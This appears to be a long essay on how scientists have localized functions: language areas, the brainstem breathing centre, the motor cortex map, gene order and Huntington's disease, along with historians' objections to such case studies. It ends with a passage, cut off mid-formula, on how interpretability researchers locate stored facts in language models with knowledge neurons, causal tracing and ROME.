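The American neurologist Norman Geschwind revived Wernicke's approach in *Disconnexion Syndromes in Animals and Man* (1965). He argued that many puzzling disorders come from damage to the fibres connecting brain areas, and he tied each explanation to a known tract. This improved on Lichtheim's diagram, which Freud had criticized for including paths that no anatomist had found.

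Geschwind's approach works well for a patient Dejerine described in 1892, who could write but could not read, even what he had just written. A stroke had destroyed his left visual cortex and the rear part of the corpus callosum, the thick bundle that joins the two halves of the brain. His right visual cortex still saw the letters, but its signals could not reach the left half, which language depended on. He could still write because writing didn't need that connection. The disconnection theory explains the case from the anatomy, whereas a theory with only centres would have needed a reading centre separate from the writing centre.

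Geschwind also assigned conduction aphasia to the arcuate fasciculus, a tract that arches from the temporal to the frontal lobe, rather than to the insula. Medical students learned the revived model for decades, and Smith reports that Lichtheim's diagram is still the usual reference in their training.

### Scanning Leborgne and Lelong

Broca chose to preserve his patients' brains in alcohol instead of cutting them up. This kept him from seeing how deep the damage went, but it let later researchers examine the brains. For *Paul Broca's historic cases* (2007), Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues scanned both brains with magnetic resonance imaging. Only the left half of Lelong's brain had survived.

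Leborgne's left hemisphere was in places half as wide as his right. The disease had destroyed the insula and the whole length of the superior longitudinal fasciculus, the bundle of fibres that includes the arcuate. The worst damage to the third frontal convolution was in its middle third, in front of the region that neurologists now usually call Broca's area. Lelong's stroke had damaged only the back part of that region. His insula had shrunk but had no lesion, and he had small lesions in the superior longitudinal fasciculus.

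Broca's two patients both had damage to a fold of cortex and to a bundle of fibres, and two cases can't show which injury caused their loss of speech. Dronkers and colleagues think the fibres contributed, because people with new injuries confined to Broca's area tend to be mute or slur their speech for only a few weeks. Lasting Broca's aphasia usually follows much larger injuries that include the surrounding cortex, the insula and the fibres below. *Broca's aphasiacs* (2009) concludes that the scans partly vindicated Broca. They confirm that the damage he reported was there and that it fell within the broad region he named.

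Andrea Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues (2021) tested the two explanations against each other in *Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome after stroke*. They studied 134 people whose strokes had damaged the left frontal lobe but spared the speech areas further back, and scored how well each person could describe a picture. More than three months after the stroke, damage to the white matter just above the insula, near the front of the arcuate fasciculus, predicted the score, but the amount of damage to Broca's area did not. People with damaged fibres and a largely spared Broca's area spoke worse than people with a damaged Broca's area and largely spared fibres. Disconnection of Broca's area alone did not explain the speech problems.

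This is strong evidence that damage to Broca's area does not cause lasting loss of speech, the symptom that made the area famous. It is weaker evidence about what the area does in a healthy brain, because other regions may take over after a stroke. The weeks of muteness suggest that the area normally contributes to speech.

### A language network without the old division of labour

Broca's area also contains distinct parts with different functions. Evelina Fedorenko, John Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-selective and domain-general regions lie side by side within Broca's area*, scanned people while they read sentences and strings of made-up words, and while they did other demanding tasks such as arithmetic and remembering locations. One part of the area responded to sentences and hardly at all to the other tasks. A neighbouring part responded to every difficult task, and more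 to the made-up words than to the sentences. The border between them varies slightly from person to person, so averaging many brains blurs the two parts into one region that seems to do everything. This may explain some of the long argument over whether Broca's area is for language.

The part that responds to sentences belongs to a network with areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes. In 2025 Cory Shain and Fedorenko looked for this network without using a language task. They used scans of more than 1,000 people doing various tasks, and in each brain grouped the places whose activity rose and fell together. One left-sided group matched the network found with sentences. This matters because areas identified only by their response to reading sentences might appear to form a single network only because of the test.

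Agata Wolna, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025), in *The extended language network*, searched 772 people's brains for language areas outside the classical regions. They found areas that respond preferentially to language in several places, including the cerebellum, the hippocampus and the middle of the frontal lobe. All the language areas together have about the volume of a strawberry. These findings count against both the holists' view that language draws on the whole cortex and the view that it is confined to two folds. The study leaves open what the newly found areas contribute.

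The evidence supports the idea of a specialized language network better than it supports Wernicke's split between a place for understanding and a place for speaking. Jennifer Hu, Fedorenko and colleagues (2023) found that the same frontal and temporal areas work both when people understand sentences and when they produce them. Wernicke's area also does less than he proposed. Marsel Mesulam and colleagues (2015) studied people with a disease that slowly wastes the language areas. Those with shrinkage in Wernicke's area could still understand single words, while those who couldn't had lost tissue mostly near the front tip of the left temporal lobe.

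Researchers still disagree about whether the areas of the network divide the work in some other way. Fedorenko's group finds that each area responds to both word meanings and sentence structure, and suspects that they all do much the same job. William Matchin and Gregory Hickok (2020), in *The Cortical Organization of Syntax*, argue instead that an area at the back of the temporal lobe builds sentence structure for both listening and speaking, and that a frontal area puts the pieces in order, mostly for speaking. They rely heavily on evidence from patients, whose grammar fails in different ways after frontal and temporal damage. Imaging evidence tends to favour the first view and lesion evidence the second. The two kinds of evidence may conflict less than the theories do, because an area can respond to many aspects of a sentence and be essential for only one of them.

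## Localizations that largely held up

Philosophers and historians write about zymase and Gall's organs because those claims went wrong in instructive ways, so these cases can't show how often localization fails. Other claims have lasted. Physiologists still place the rhythm of breathing in the brainstem and the control of movement in a strip of cortex. Geneticists still place genes in a fixed order along chromosomes and trace Huntington's disease to a single gene. Researchers have revised all four claims, sometimes heavily, without moving the activity elsewhere.

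### A breathing centre in the brainstem

In the early nineteenth century, the French physician Julien Legallois found that a decapitated rabbit's body stayed alive if he tied off the blood vessels and kept blowing air into the lungs, so it had mainly lost the ability to breathe. To find the source of that ability, he opened the skull of a live young rabbit and removed the brain slice by slice, as Neuroscientifically Challenged's *History of neuroscience* recounts. The rabbit kept breathing without its cerebrum, its cerebellum and much of its brainstem, but stopped when he reached the part of the medulla where the vagus nerve begins.

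Flourens, in *Vital Spot of the Medulla Oblongata* (1852), narrowed what he described as the seat of life to a point the size of a pin's head. He could push a sharp instrument in just above or below it without stopping the breathing, but piercing the spot itself killed the animal at once. The physiologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard objected that death was not always immediate and came partly from the heart stopping. According to *Dr. E. Brown-Séquard on the Physiology and Pathology of the Nervous System* (1858), frogs and their relatives could live for more than four months without any medulla, while birds lasted only minutes. Frogs also take in oxygen through the skin, so they can survive without the breathing movements that depend on Flourens's spot.

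Flourens was also slightly off about the position of the breathing centre. His spot is near the back surface of the medulla, while the modern one is towards the front. In *Pre-Bötzinger complex*, Smith, Ellenberger and colleagues (1991) located it using the brainstems of newborn rats, which keep producing a breathing rhythm in a dish. They shaved off thin sections until the rhythm stopped. Removing only this small region was enough to stop it, and a slice about 0.3 millimetres thick that contained the region kept a rhythm going. In rodents the region has about 3,000 nerve cells on each side, according to *The integrated brain network that controls respiration*.

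Findings in slices from newborn rats may not hold in breathing adults, but later experiments addressed much of that concern. *Silencing preBötzinger complex somatostatin-expressing neurons induces persistent apnea in awake rat* (2008) reports that rapidly silencing one type of cell in the preBötzinger complex left awake rats making no breathing movements. Vann, Pham and colleagues (2018), in *Dbx1 Pre-Bötzinger Complex Interneurons Comprise the Core Inspiratory Oscillator for Breathing*, used adult mice in which light could silence or excite another class of cells. Silencing them for several seconds slowed or stopped breathing, and exciting them sped it up. Silencing them for a tenth of a second during an in-breath brought the next breath forward, and doing so during an out-breath delayed it. This is strong evidence that the cells help to set the rhythm, since silencing a region that merely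 permitted breathing might stop it but would be unlikely to reset its timing so precisely.

Physiologists have since narrowed the claim to breathing in. *Respiratory rhythm generation* divides a breath into three phases: inspiration, a braking phase as air starts to leave, and active expiration, which pushes air out. *Interactions between respiratory oscillators in adult rats* places the rhythm of active expiration in a separate region further up the medulla. The borders between regions are also less sharp than their separate names imply. Baertsch, Reily and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Breathing Control*, cite recordings from more than 15,000 nerve cells along this part of the brainstem, in which cells active at different phases are not grouped into separate compartments. They also point out that animals may still gasp after small lesions of the pre-Bötzinger complex abolish normal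 breathing. During severe oxygen shortage, a larger stretch of the brainstem can produce the rhythm.

Gasping shows that other tissue can start a breath in an emergency, but the silencing experiments suggest that it doesn't start ordinary breaths. Physiologists have known for 35 years where the rhythm arises, but they still disagree about how the region makes it. In one theory, the rhythm comes from cells that fire in bursts on their own, and in another it comes from the way cells excite one another. In computer simulations that Baertsch and colleagues describe, the network kept its rhythm without any self-bursting cells, but not without a particular sodium current.

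### The map of movement

In 1870 the German researchers Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig passed weak currents through the exposed cortex of dogs and found places where the current moved particular muscles on the opposite side of the body. When they removed the area for a forepaw, the dog used that paw badly. These results, like Ferrier's paralysed monkey, suggested that this part of the cortex controls movement. From the 1930s the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the cortex of patients during operations and summarized the results as a *homunculus*, a distorted little man drawn along the motor cortex from foot to face.

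Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues (2023), in *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex*, found that three areas interrupt Penfield's map of the body. They scanned seven people at rest, for about 3 to 30 hours each, and looked for places whose activity rose and fell together. The foot, hand and mouth areas were where Penfield had put them. The three interrupting areas were strongly connected to one another and to a network involved in planning actions. Averaged scans from about 50,000 people showed the same pattern.

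Two participants also made 25 movements in the scanner. On Penfield's map, moving one body part should produce a single peak of activity along the strip. Most movements produced two, because each of the three old areas is arranged in rings, for example with the toes at the centre and the ankle, knee and hip around them. The interrupting areas responded at least a little to most movements, and strongly to tensing the abdomen. In a separate task they were more active while people prepared to move a hand or foot than while they moved it. Sadiq and Waugh (2026), in *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network*, found them 3.4 times as active during the cue as during the movement.

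Penfield could easily have missed these areas. Only about half the sites he stimulated produced a movement, and surgeons historically did not record the sites that produced none. When Gordon and colleagues re-examined a recent set of stimulations, they found a patch where stimulation had produced no movement in any patient, which matched the middle interrupting area. Penfield called the homunculus "a cartoon of representation in which scientific accuracy is impossible".

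An area's failure to respond to a current weak enough to be safe is poor evidence about what it does, and most of the evidence that the interrupting areas are involved in planning comes from measurements of blood flow. But *A generalized epilepsy network derived from brain abnormalities and deep brain stimulation* gives some separate support for treating these areas as a distinct system. It describes a network, identified from patients with epilepsy, that matches the interrupting areas better than the areas for leg, hand and mouth. Neurologists can still use the old map to predict which limb a small injury is likely to weaken, but they can no longer assume that the whole strip represents body parts.

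### Genes in a row

The first evidence that genes are on chromosomes came from microscopy. *The contributions of Nettie Stevens to the field of sex chromosome biology* describes how Stevens examined the cells of many insects and showed in 1905 that inheriting a Y chromosome goes with being male. In 1910 Morgan found that white eyes in fruit flies are inherited along with the X chromosome. The next year Sturtevant, still an undergraduate, realized that he could use such results to put genes in order, and he spent most of the night on it, according to his account quoted in *The Roots of Bioinformatics*.

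The two chromosomes of a pair exchange segments when an animal makes eggs or sperm, so genes that began on the same chromosome can end up apart. An exchange is more likely to occur between two genes that are farther apart, so Sturtevant used the percentage of offspring in which two genes had separated as a measure of distance. For example, if genes A and B separate in 5 per cent of offspring and B and C in 10 per cent, then A and C should separate in about 15 per cent if B lies in the middle, or about 5 per cent if A does.

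This could easily have failed. Five genes make ten pairs, but a line of five genes has only four gaps, so four numbers have to account for ten measurements. Distant genes did separate less often than the sum of the gaps between them, but there is a reason for that too. Two exchanges between the same pair of genes put them back together. If exchanges in neighbouring gaps occur independently, with frequencies *r*₁ and *r*₂, the outer genes separate with frequency

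*r*₁ + *r*₂ − 2*r*₁*r*₂

Gaps of 5 and 10 per cent give 14 per cent. Two gaps of 30 per cent give 42 per cent, well short of their sum of 60 per cent.

Bridges then combined the crosses with microscopy. A male fly normally gets his X chromosome from his mother, so when white-eyed females mate with red-eyed males, the sons should have white eyes. Very rarely, one has red eyes. Bridges reasoned that such a son must have inherited his father's X and no Y chromosome, and he confirmed this under the microscope. *Sex chromosome evolution* dates the discovery of these males to 1914.

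The genetic map survived, but geneticists had to give up the idea that a gene's position doesn't affect what it does. In 1925 Sturtevant found that two copies of the mutation Bar, which narrows a fly's eye, narrow it more when they lie side by side on one chromosome than when they lie on separate ones. *Technology in scientific practice* argues that the habit of thinking in single genes led Muller, when he began irradiating flies, to study only changes in individual genes, though X-rays can rearrange whole stretches of chromosome. The distances on the map also changed, because exchanges happen more often in some stretches of DNA than in others, but the order of the genes mostly stayed the same.

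### One gene for a disease

Geneticists traced Huntington's disease, a fatal disorder that slowly damages movement, thinking and mood, to a single gene. Each child of an affected parent has a one in two chance of inheriting it. In 1983 researchers studying large families found that the disease is inherited together with a marker on chromosome 4, and in 1993 they identified the gene, *HTT*. In part of this gene, the DNA letters CAG repeat. People who inherit 40 or more repeats develop the disease if they live long enough, and those with 36 to 39 may or may not.

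In Huntington's disease, more repeats in the *HTT* gene bring earlier symptoms, but the number of repeats accounts for only 50 to 70 per cent of the disease's onset and severity, according to *Genomic Mosaicism Formed by Somatic Variation in the Aging and Diseased Brain*. Researchers searched the rest of the genome for modifier genes, and Lahue (2020), in *New developments in Huntington's disease and other triplet repeat diseases*, reports that most of those they found are DNA repair genes. This was surprising because the usual view was that the faulty protein made from *HTT* slowly poisons nerve cells, and DNA repair has no obvious part in that.

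The repair genes matter because the repeats grow during a person's life. *A genetic association study of glutamine-encoding DNA sequence structures* measured this growth in the blood of 734 people. Movement symptoms began earlier in people whose repeats had grown more, and variants in four repair genes were associated with the rate of growth. The DNA triplets CAG and CAA both code for the amino acid glutamine, so two people can make identical proteins from different DNA. The number of uninterrupted CAGs predicted the course of the disease better than the number of glutamines did, which is hard to explain if the inherited protein alone determines that course.

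In 2025 Robert Handsaker and colleagues published measurements of the repeats in single nerve cells from postmortem human brains. *The breaking point where repeat expansion triggers neuronal collapse in Huntington's disease* (Flower and Tabrizi, 2025) summarizes their finding that the number of repeats in a vulnerable cell grows from 40 to 60 over about 50 years, and that the cell collapses only after the number passes 150. Kashin, Lee and colleagues (2025) then found, in *A shared DNA-repeat toxicity threshold*, that cells in the cortex and striatum share this threshold but reach it at different rates. So one inherited fault can damage two brain areas on different schedules without damage in one causing damage in the other.

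This account of the mechanism may change. *Double strand breaks drive toxicity in a Huntington's disease mouse model* (2026) attributes the harm to breaks in the DNA, with or without growth of the repeats. Both accounts begin with the same mutation in *HTT*. In a small study of patients, a treatment that silences *HTT* also slowed the loss of tissue in the striatum. The claim that has held up is that a fault in *HTT* explains why some people get the disease and others don't, and nobody infers from this that *HTT* is the gene for steady movement.

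### Comparing survivors with failures

The table compares these four claims with four that failed. "Adding" a part means either stimulating it or supplying it to a system that lacks it. The entries for the claims that held up include evidence that came long after the original claims.

| Claim | Activity narrowly described | Independent methods agreed | Removing and adding both worked as predicted | Part close to input or output |
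|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing centre | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Movement map | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Order of genes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Huntington's gene | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Zymase | yes | no | yes | yes |
| One factor per trait | yes | no | yes | no |
| Gall's organs | no | no | no | no |
| Broca's area for speech | yes | no | no | yes |

These localizations may have held up partly because they involved activities that are easy to measure. With much the same methods, Flourens got breathing roughly right and the cerebral hemispheres badly wrong. Breathing plainly continues or stops, whereas he judged a pigeon's perception by whether it bumped into things. Being close to input or output doesn't separate the localizations that held up from those that failed, though it probably made the movement map easier to find, since anyone can see a leg twitch.

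A narrow description does not guarantee that a localization will hold up. Zymase had a precise one, the enzyme that turns sugar into alcohol, and it still failed. Some of the localizations that survived became narrow only through revision. Flourens called a spot in the brainstem the seat of life, but the pre-Bötzinger complex is now credited only with producing the in-breath. Warburg's enzyme was first thought to account for all of respiration, and the claim that survived is that it is the part that reacts with oxygen.

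Zymase also passed the test of removal and addition, but Buchner tested the juice as a whole, so his result couldn't show how many enzymes it contained. Only his claim about location has lasted. Three of the four survivors are also mainly claims about where something is, and the fourth, Huntington's, is about which fault starts a disease. None of the four is now understood as a single component doing the whole job alone.

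Independent methods agree on every localization that held up and on none of those that failed. This may be because different methods tend to mislead in different ways. Breeding flies and looking at their chromosomes, for example, share few weaknesses. But researchers try more methods on a claim the longer it lasts, so the agreement may partly be a result of the claim's survival. In 1852 the evidence for the breathing centre came almost entirely from cutting experiments, and its entry for agreement between methods would have been "no". Only the order of genes and the movement map had support from two kinds of evidence near the start.

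Eight cases are also too few to rule out luck. If every entry in the table were a coin toss, a given column would match the outcomes with at most two exceptions 37 times in 256, or about 14 per cent of the time. With four independent columns, at least one would do that well about 46 per cent of the time, so the record of removal and addition is no evidence of a rule. A perfect match in at least one column would occur less than 2 per cent of the time, which favours independent methods. But that figure assumes that whoever chose the cases and filled in the table did not know which claims had survived.

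Estimating the failure rate would require a list of claims chosen without regard to their outcomes, such as every claim about a brain area's function published in one journal in one year. Researchers could rate each claim on these features using only the original paper, before looking up how well it held up.

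## Historians' objections to these reconstructions

In most of Bechtel and Richardson's cases, scientists first attributed a function to one part and later to several. These sciences may have developed that way, but histories written with the outcome known tend to select the steps that led to it. Historians who went back to the original papers have found that a more complicated explanation was often already in print when the simple one prevailed.

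### Who believed in zymase

*History of Biology*, an encyclopedia article, gives the usual version of the fermentation story, in which Buchner thought zymase was a single enzyme, others soon showed that it contained several, and the work discredited the protoplasm theory.

The order is too neat, because Neumeister and Wroblewski proposed many enzymes almost as soon as Buchner proposed one. The two ideas competed before anyone arranged them as stages. Buchner also distinguished enzymes from protoplasm less sharply than the story requires. In an 1897 paper, translated in *Eduard Buchner (1860-1917)*, he compared zymase with invertin, another yeast enzyme. Water extracts invertin even from yeast that has been heated at 150 °C for an hour, but he could not extract zymase that way. He concluded that zymase is closer to the living protoplasm of the cell than invertin is.

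In 1972 Robert Kohler studied who had accepted zymase and found that opinions followed professions much more closely than he had expected. Scientists who worked for the brewing industry mostly disbelieved Buchner, while immunologists and enzyme researchers welcomed the discovery. Kohler had earlier traced Buchner's press juice to the bacteriology of Buchner's brother Hans. An 1898 notice, *Production of Plasmatic Cell Juices*, shows the connection by describing both Hans Buchner's method of grinding cells and pressing out their contents, at up to 1,500 atmospheres, and Martin Hahn's attempts to immunize and treat patients with juices from bacteria. For readers interested in such work, zymase was good news because it suggested that pressing could extract a cell's active substances in working order, and they had little reason to care how many enzymes were in the juice.

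If the question in 1897 was whether a cell's chemistry can run without the cell, Buchner answered it correctly. Zymase is a failed localization only as an answer to how many agents cause fermentation. *Looking Back*, a short history of enzymes, similarly corrects the familiar account of a contest between Pasteur the vitalist and Liebig the mechanist, since Pasteur thought that yeast fermented sugar by chemical means.

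### Peas of every shade

In genetics, a well-known scientist defended the complicated account from the start. In 1902, two years after botanists rediscovered Mendel's paper, the Oxford zoologist W. F. R. Weldon published a criticism of it that included a colour plate of pea seeds. The seeds ran through every shade from yellow to green, even within varieties that breeders considered pure. Weldon argued that Mendel's two categories hid this variation, and that the effect of a hereditary factor depends on the rest of the organism's ancestry and on its surroundings.

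Gregory Radick, who has studied the book on inheritance that Weldon left unfinished when he died in 1906, thinks biology lost a serious alternative. To test part of it, he and Annie Jamieson taught one group of students a genetics course that began with the ways context changes what genes do, while another group took the usual course, which begins with Mendel's peas. Students on the Weldon-style course became less inclined to think that genes fix a person's traits, and the others hardly changed. The study was small and concerned teaching, so it can't show that research would have gone as well without starting from Mendel's simple cases.

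Bateson's side had a practical advantage because it could make predictions that any breeder with a garden could check, such as a cross giving nine coloured plants to seven white ones. Weldon offered nothing so easy to test. But this means geneticists set aside the dependence on context because they could do more without it, then recovered it piece by piece by studying modifier genes and primroses that change colour with the temperature. A history that starts with unit characters makes this dependence look like a late discovery.

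### Brain researchers who fit neither camp

Histories of brain research often describe the field as alternating between localizers and holists. Tizard warns against making too much of this, because nobody since Gall has held either view in its pure form. Even Flourens was a holist only about the hemispheres, and later holists applied the idea to even less of the brain.

Tizard also doubts that localization won in the 1870s because physiologists had found the centres. Their results were too inconsistent for that. Removing the frontal lobes paralysed the trunk according to Munk, paralysed the muscles of the head and eyes according to Ferrier, and did nothing noticeable according to Schäfer. Tizard argues that localization won because these men already thought of the mind as simple ideas joined by association, and of the body as a society of cells, so they expected to find separate centres joined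 by fibres. William James mocked this habit at the time, writing that psychologists draw circles joined by lines and, when they hear that nerve cells send out fibres, conclude that "Nature has realised our diagram for us".

Even Tizard's article simplifies the history in places. It dates Broca's speech centre to 1861, four years too early, and gives Gall 37 faculties instead of 27.

Young has a deeper objection to treating the period from Gall to Ferrier as progress on one problem. Gall wanted faculties that fitted the lives of people and animals, whereas Ferrier mapped sensations and movements, units that came from the philosophical psychology Gall had rejected. Experimenters could look for these units anywhere in the nervous system, which was a great advantage. But Young holds that researchers gained this advantage by giving up functions that matter to an animal's life, and that modern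 work was, if anything, further than Gall from asking what the brain's functions are. That judgment is about fifty years old and was probably too harsh even then, but the historical point stands, because Ferrier was answering a different question from Gall's, though with better evidence.

The order also fails at the beginning. Many of the medieval writers who placed mental powers in the cavities of the brain described thought as passing from one cavity to the next, centuries before Gall gave each talent its own organ. For the later period, Sayers (2016) reviews *Localization and its Discontents*, in which the historian Katja Guenther follows localizing and connection-based approaches side by side through the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The Viennese anatomist Theodor Meynert used the example of a bleating lamb to explain how connections let a sound call up an image, and Penfield was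 still assigning functions to places in the cortex long afterwards.

### Interests behind the maps

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star, in *Regions of the Mind* (1989), asked why British physicians and physiologists held on to localization between 1870 and 1906 despite so many conflicting findings. Part of her answer was that surgeons needed a map to know where to open a skull, and that a map gave the new specialists in nervous disease something other doctors lacked. Star also described how neurologists and physiologists relied on each other's evidence. When a patient's symptoms did not match the damage, neurologists could blame the untidy lesion and cite experiments on monkeys, and physiologists could cite the patients when the monkey results were inconsistent.

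If Star is right, two groups can seem to confirm each other because each covers the other's gaps. This affects any argument that relies on independent methods, including the one that favours the breathing centre over zymase. To test whether such a confirmation is real, we can ask whether the second method could have contradicted the first, and whether anyone would have accepted the contradiction. Bridges's fly experiments pass this test, because finding a Y chromosome under the microscope would have refuted his prediction. Ferrier's visual centre fails it, because he kept defending it despite other physiologists' conflicting results.

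Cornel (2017), in *Something Old, Something New, Something Pseudo, Something True*, extends the argument to the United States by tracing the insult "new phrenology". Uttal was far from the first to use it against a rival's work. In the 1840s the phrenologist George Combe applied it to what he considered poor copies of Gall's system, and the physiologist Joseph Buchanan later used it proudly for his own method of measuring the soul. Around 1900 some localizers claimed the name, among them Allen Starr, who wrote that the new phrenology was saving lives, while their opponents used it to say that they had barely got past Gall. Cornel finds no clear ideological line between the two sides, which differed more in how they used the label than in their principles.

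Cornel found more than 1,200 uses on Google Scholar, only about 6 per cent of them from before the 1980s. Most recent writers take it for granted that phrenology was pseudoscience, though many physicians respected it until well into the twentieth century. An account that moves from Gall's error to real science repeats a distinction that interested parties drew partly to promote themselves.

### Choosing cases that fit

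In 2001 the philosopher Joseph Pitt described the general problem with historical case studies as a dilemma. If philosophers choose a case because it illustrates their claim, nobody can be sure that they haven't shaped the history to suit it. If they start from the case instead, they can't generalize from one case, or even two or three.

Even if all four cases developed from one part to several, they would be weak evidence for a rule. If only half of all localizations developed this way, four drawn at random would still all do so one time in sixteen. Fermentation, respiration, genetics and the brain were also not drawn at random. If authors look for cases that show a pattern, the cases will show it whether the pattern is common or rare.

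The usual lists of failed localizations leave out hysteria. The neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot tried to explain its paralyses and loss of feeling by the anatomical principles that had worked for other nervous diseases. As Harrington recounts, the symptoms responded to social cues, and hypnotic suggestion could change or remove them. Freud then reinterpreted the disorder as the result of traumatic memories and treated the brain as more or less irrelevant. This case went quite differently from the listed ones, because nobody divided hysteria among several brain areas and the subject left neurology.

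In 1971 Imre Lakatos proposed that philosophers write a *rational reconstruction*, the story of how a science should have developed according to a theory of good method, and use footnotes to record where the real events differed. Thomas Kuhn replied that this was philosophers making up their own examples. Lakatos had a fair point, since every historian selects, and it is better to select by a stated theory than by an unstated one. But a reconstruction can't then serve as evidence for the theory used to select its events. Bechtel and Richardson stay much closer to the documents than Lakatos proposed to, but calling zymase a "direct localization" already applies the scheme that the case is meant to support.

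Judging past localizations by present knowledge is also unreliable, because present knowledge changes. A historian writing in 1908, just after Marie's attack, could have listed Broca's area among the failures. One writing in 1970, after Geschwind, would have listed it among the successes, and stroke studies since then have partly reversed that judgment. Hindsight also hides the good reasons scientists had for ideas that were later rejected. Historians of biochemistry once called the years from 1910 to 1930 a dark age because so many chemists studied the cell as a colloid, a suspension of fine particles. Some now see that work as an understandable bridge between nineteenth-century cell biology and the later study of large protein molecules. Young calls Gall's idea that the skull follows the shape of the brain extremely plausible for its time.

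### What defenders can answer

Bechtel and Richardson describe fallible heuristics and choice points, not a law of progress. On that reading, Neumeister, Weldon and Charcot do not count against their account, because each made a different choice. The professional loyalties that Kohler and Star describe help to explain who chose what.

The reply is good, but a scheme that allows every branch can't be wrong about any of them. Its one testable claim is that early accounts should err by having too few parts, and mostly they did. But Szent-Györgyi's version of the respiratory chain had one link too many, the four-carbon acids, and biochemists later added to the chain an energy-rich compound that did not exist. Researchers who borrow a successful model from a neighbouring problem can evidently add parts as well as miss them.

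Richard Burian replied to Pitt, also in 2001. He agreed that case studies won't yield universal rules, but argued that careful ones can support limited generalizations that further cases may overturn, especially when philosophers compare work done in different settings. His examples include biologists from several disciplines who identified the same hidden entity in different ways and corrected one another's biases. This is a more hopeful version of what Star described, and the same test applies, namely whether one method could have contradicted the other.

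Katherina Kinzel (2015) takes a position between them. Historians build a case by choosing where it begins, who matters and what counts as its outcome, so their theories affect even the facts they report. Kinzel concludes that cases can give philosophical claims only limited support. The episodes above support this conclusion. In the case of zymase, a scheme of stages shaped the philosophers' account, but the documents gave Kohler enough evidence to write a different one.

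One well-documented case is enough to show that an error is possible, regardless of why its author chose it. For example, the experiments on Nif in finches show that brief silencing and permanent removal can give opposite answers. Researchers can start checking for this discrepancy without knowing how often it occurs.

### Three uses of a template

The cases remain useful, almost unchanged, as a checklist of possible errors, because each item needs only one sound example and the historians' corrections mostly don't affect the experiments. For example, Buchner's tests could not count enzymes, whatever question his readers had in mind. The historians' work also adds to the checklist the question of whether two methods that agreed could have given different results.

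The cases don't show how likely a localization is to fail, or that an account with several parts acting in sequence will replace it. The activity may instead drop out of the field, as hysteria did, or turn out to depend on a state that several parts maintain, as ATP synthesis does. The cases support only a conditional warning. If every test of a claim treated a piece of the system as a unit, it is still an open question whether that piece contains a single agent.

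The cases don't establish that researchers should start with one part and complicate the account later. That would require a comparison with scientists who had similar resources but started from a complicated account, and Weldon died before he could provide one. Bechtel may still be right that simple claims are easier to refute, but his argument rests on reasoning about tests, and the histories support it only modestly. They do show that researchers can recover from a wrong and simple start. Buchner, Castle and Warburg each revised or gave up such claims during his own career, after he or someone else had run an experiment that could contradict them.

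## Where a language model stores a fact

A language model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". It learned that fact in training, so the fact must be somewhere in its weights. Since about 2021, interpretability researchers have tried to find out where. They usually divide a fact into a subject, a relation and an answer (here the Space Needle, its location, and Seattle) and look for the part of the network that supplies the answer.

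Almost all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word of the text. Every layer adds to these lists, first through its attention heads and then through a *feed-forward block*, which processes each word's list separately. Some researchers had already described the feed-forward block as a memory, in which the first set of weights detects a pattern and the second adds the associated content, so the early searches concentrated on these blocks.

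### A few neurons for the capital of Ireland

The first well-known answer named individual neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, an early model that fills in blanks. Its 12 feed-forward blocks contain 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all. To find the neurons behind "The capital of Ireland is ___", they went through four steps:

1. They recorded the probability that BERT gave to "Dublin".
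2. They raised one neuron from zero to its normal value in 20 small steps and added up the resulting changes in that probability. The total amounts to the difference between having the neuron and not having it, so this is in effect an ablation of one neuron at a time.
3. They kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth as high as the best one.
4. They repeated the procedure with other wordings of the same fact and kept the neurons that turned up for most of them, so that neurons responding to a particular phrase would drop out.

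Two neurons remained, both near the top of the network. They responded strongly to a sentence stating that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, and much more weakly to one calling Dublin an iconic destination in Ireland. So they seemed to respond to the capital relation and not just to the two names.

Across more than 27,000 facts, the method found about four neurons per fact. Silencing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31 per cent. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active made almost no difference. Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by altering what these neurons add to the list, and the model ranked the new answer first in 34 per cent of cases. Making the same change to random neurons never put the new answer first.

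These results are good evidence that the chosen neurons help to produce the answer, but much weaker evidence that they hold the fact, because the answer kept about 70 per cent of its probability without them. The small number of neurons is also partly a result of the method, since the team adjusted the cut-off in the fourth step until the average fell between two and five. The team called its studies preliminary, but the name "knowledge neurons" suggests that the neurons store facts.

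### Tracing the Space Needle

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. They used GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that reads from left to right and predicts the next word. For the Space Needle, the procedure takes three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model receives the normal sentence, and the researcher records its internal values at every word and layer.
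2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle" before the first layer, and the model loses most of its information about the subject.
3. In the restoration runs, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back the clean values at one word and one layer. The increase in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much those values contribute.

When Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced this example in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

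Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the values at layer 15 for the last word of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this seemed to come from the feed-forward blocks. Restoring one feed-forward block's contribution there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. There was a second peak in the last layers at the end of the sentence, but any method would find one there because that is where the model produces its answer.

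Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers take in a subject and output its properties, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of these blocks could hold any fact.

They tested the proposal by rewriting facts, using a method called ROME. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds the *key*, *k*, which is the pattern of activity that the subject's name produces inside one block. It then searches for a *value*, *v*, an output from that block that would make the model answer "Paris". Finally it changes the block's second set of weights, *W*, to

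*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ

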